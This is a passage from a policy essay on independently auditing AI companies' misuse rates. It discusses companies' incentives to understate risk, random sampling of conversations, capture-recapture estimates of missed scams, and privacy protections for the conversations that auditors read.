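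A shared fund would make the arrangement more like the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat, but the companies would still choose their assessors. Nobody has yet arranged for a second assessor to repeat the first one's work. Such a check would also require common methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that results are hard to compare when assessors use different methods, EconoTimes reported.

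### Whether companies have reason to mislead

Charnock and colleagues think AI developers have “only weak incentives to mislead” in their reports. They are writing about models that companies use internally, but the argument could also apply to misuse. California requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce serious risks, and regulators can return to these documents if a claim turns out to be false. An outright lie would also require many employees to stay silent, and any of them could talk to a journalist. But Charnock and colleagues add that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check them.

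Anthropic's reports allow a partial test, because METR saw both the public and private versions of one report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

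Anthropic didn't lie, since its best estimate was below 2, but it left out the uncertainty and mentioned only the safer-sounding side of that threshold. It had also given METR the version that made the comparison possible, which a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to do. In an earlier case, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected the public report to change after the review. In both cases, Anthropic stated a conclusion more firmly than its evidence justified, and outsiders noticed because they could read more than the public could.

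The argument that companies have little incentive to mislead holds better for lies than for favourable wording. Suppose publishing a false misuse rate would protect $20 million of sales, and exposure would cost the company $200 million. Lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. For a figure that no outsider can recalculate, the chance may well be that low, unless an employee talks. If the company uses a narrow definition instead, the figure is true and there may be no penalty. Giving an outsider regular access to the records would raise the chance of exposing a lie and let the outsider apply a wider definition to the same conversations.

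### Sampling conversations at random

An outsider could draw a random sample of an AI company's conversations, label them in a secure room and publish the rate of misuse. AI companies already provide much of what this would require. Transluce, for example, is to work on OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's offices and can read many transcripts from training and testing. A misuse study would need real customers' conversations instead.

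The auditor first writes down its definition of misuse, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. The company then fixes the list of all conversations from a set period, such as the previous month, including those of paying and business customers. It can prove later that it didn't remove any by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry. After that, someone draws the random numbers that select the sample, perhaps from a public lottery. If the company knew the numbers before fixing the list, it could arrange the list so that harmless conversations were selected.

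Misuse is rare, so a simple random sample contains few cases. The auditor can get a better estimate by using its own classifier to sort conversations into suspicious and ordinary groups, then reading a larger share of the suspicious group. The table shows a hypothetical month with 100 million conversations.

| | Suspicious | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 99 million | 100 million |
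| Read by the auditor | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Found to be harmful | 500 | 3 | 503 |
| Estimated harmful in the whole group | 100,000 | 19,800 | 119,800 |

The auditor scales up each group separately. Ten percent of the suspicious conversations it read were harmful, so it estimates 100,000 harmful conversations among the million suspicious ones. Three of the 15,000 ordinary conversations it read were harmful, so it estimates 19,800 among the 99 million ordinary ones. The estimated overall rate is 0.12 percent, with a plausible range of about 0.10 to 0.16 percent. With a simple random sample of 20,000, the auditor would expect to find only 24 harmful conversations, and the range would be wider, about 0.08 to 0.18 percent.

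Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three cases in the ordinary group, each of which represents 6,600 conversations. An auditor who skipped that group to save time would report 0.10 percent and miss a sixth of the misuse. A company that wanted a low figure would have good reason to suggest skipping it.

Reading 20,000 conversations at two minutes each would take about 670 hours, or a month's work for four people. Having a second person label every conversation independently would double the time but show how often readers disagree. The auditor could then publish separate rates for paid and free accounts, which is the most important comparison for judging whether a company tolerates misuse that earns it money. To find misuse that only becomes visible over several conversations, the auditor would have to sample accounts and read a full week of conversations from each.

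The company could check the report for private details and for information that would help people evade its detectors. It should not be able to change the rate, but it could publish its objections alongside it. Like the company's own counts, the rate would leave out misuse of open-weight models that people run privately.

### Estimating what the company missed

The auditor can also compare two lists to estimate how many cases the company missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked.

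Suppose that, in one week's conversations, the company flags 900 scams and the auditor, searching separately, finds 600. If 400 scams are on both lists, the company had caught two thirds of those that the auditor found. If it also caught two thirds of all the others, its 900 cases are two thirds of the total, which must be 1,350:

total = company's cases × auditor's cases ÷ cases on both lists = 900 × 600 ÷ 400 = 1,350

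| | Auditor found | Auditor missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company flagged | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Company missed | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| Total | 600 | 750 | 1,350 |

The company therefore missed 450 cases, or a third. The two lists together contain 1,100 different scams, which leaves an estimated 250 that neither side saw. Chance adds an uncertainty of about 60 cases either way.

The calculation assumes the two searches are independent, meaning that the auditor is just as likely to find a scam the company caught as one it missed. This often won't be true, because both sides will easily find a scammer who writes openly in English, and both may miss one who writes in Khmer or asks only for harmless-looking translations. If there were another 650 such scams that neither side could recognise, the counts would still be 900, 600 and 400, and the formula would still give 1,350. But the true total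 would be 2,000, and the company would have missed 55 percent of the scams instead of a third.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low because the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate can also be too high. If the company mainly searched free accounts and the auditor mainly searched paid ones, only 200 cases might appear on both lists, and the formula would give 2,700. Mistaken accusations also raise the estimate. If 100 of the auditor's 600 cases were harmless and the company had flagged none of those 100, the correct estimate would be 900 × 500 ÷ 400, or 1,125. Both sides therefore have to check their cases by hand, and they have to count the same unit, such as conversations or accounts.

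The auditor can make the searches more independent by using a different classifier, employing people who read other languages and starting from victims' complaints rather than the company's flags. It can also test whether the two searches tend to miss the same scams by asking outsiders to create 100 varied scam conversations on the service without telling either search team. If the searches are independent, both should miss about 19 of the 100, because the company misses a third and the auditor misses five ninths. If both miss 40, the estimate of 1,350 is probably too low. However, the test conversations have to resemble real scams, and the people who write them may overlook the same tricks as the search teams.

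Having people read a random sample of conversations in full avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't rely on a detector to choose what they see. It still misses scams that no reader would recognise. The two methods work well together, because the sample estimates how common misuse is and the comparison of lists shows how much of it the company catches.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and few expect a stranger to read what they write. Businesses put trade secrets into their conversations, and some have contracts that forbid the AI company from storing those conversations. European law also restricts using personal data for new purposes. These objections are serious even if the auditor never misuses the data. However, a company's own staff and software already examine some conversations for abuse, so the sample would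 add new readers to an existing practice.

In the example, the auditor reads 20,000 of 100 million conversations, or one in 5,000. The auditor reads one in 200 of the suspicious conversations and one in 6,600 of the rest, so a novelist who writes about fraud is much more likely to have a conversation read than someone who asks for recipes.

Software can remove names, addresses and account numbers before anyone reads the text. This protects most people, but a detailed story about a small town can still identify someone. Auditors can work on computers that don't allow copying, sign confidentiality agreements and take away only totals. They could also run their classifier on the company's machines and read only the conversations it labels with low confidence. People would then see far fewer conversations, but the measured misuse rate would depend more on the classifier's mistakes, so auditors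 would still have to read a small random sample of the rest.

Published totals can also identify people if a category is small. A common remedy is differential privacy, which adds a little random noise to each count. Noise of about 10 hardly affects a count of 600 scams, and it keeps readers from working out whether a particular conversation was counted. The same noise would make a count of four useless, so the auditor would have to combine rare kinds of misuse into larger groups.

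Asking users for permission would be the most respectful solution, but it would distort the misuse rate just as relying on donated chat histories would. A company could instead tell users in advance that an auditor may read a small random sample of chats, and apply the rule to everyone. Some misusers would then move to a rival, which is one reason to require all large companies to do the same sampling.

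Where a contract forbids storing conversations, the company can run the auditor's classifier during the conversation and keep only the label. Nobody could check those labels afterwards, so the auditor should report them separately. The auditor should also leave out images of child sexual abuse, because handling them is a crime for almost everyone. For that category, it should rely on authorised staff and the clearing house that receives the reports.
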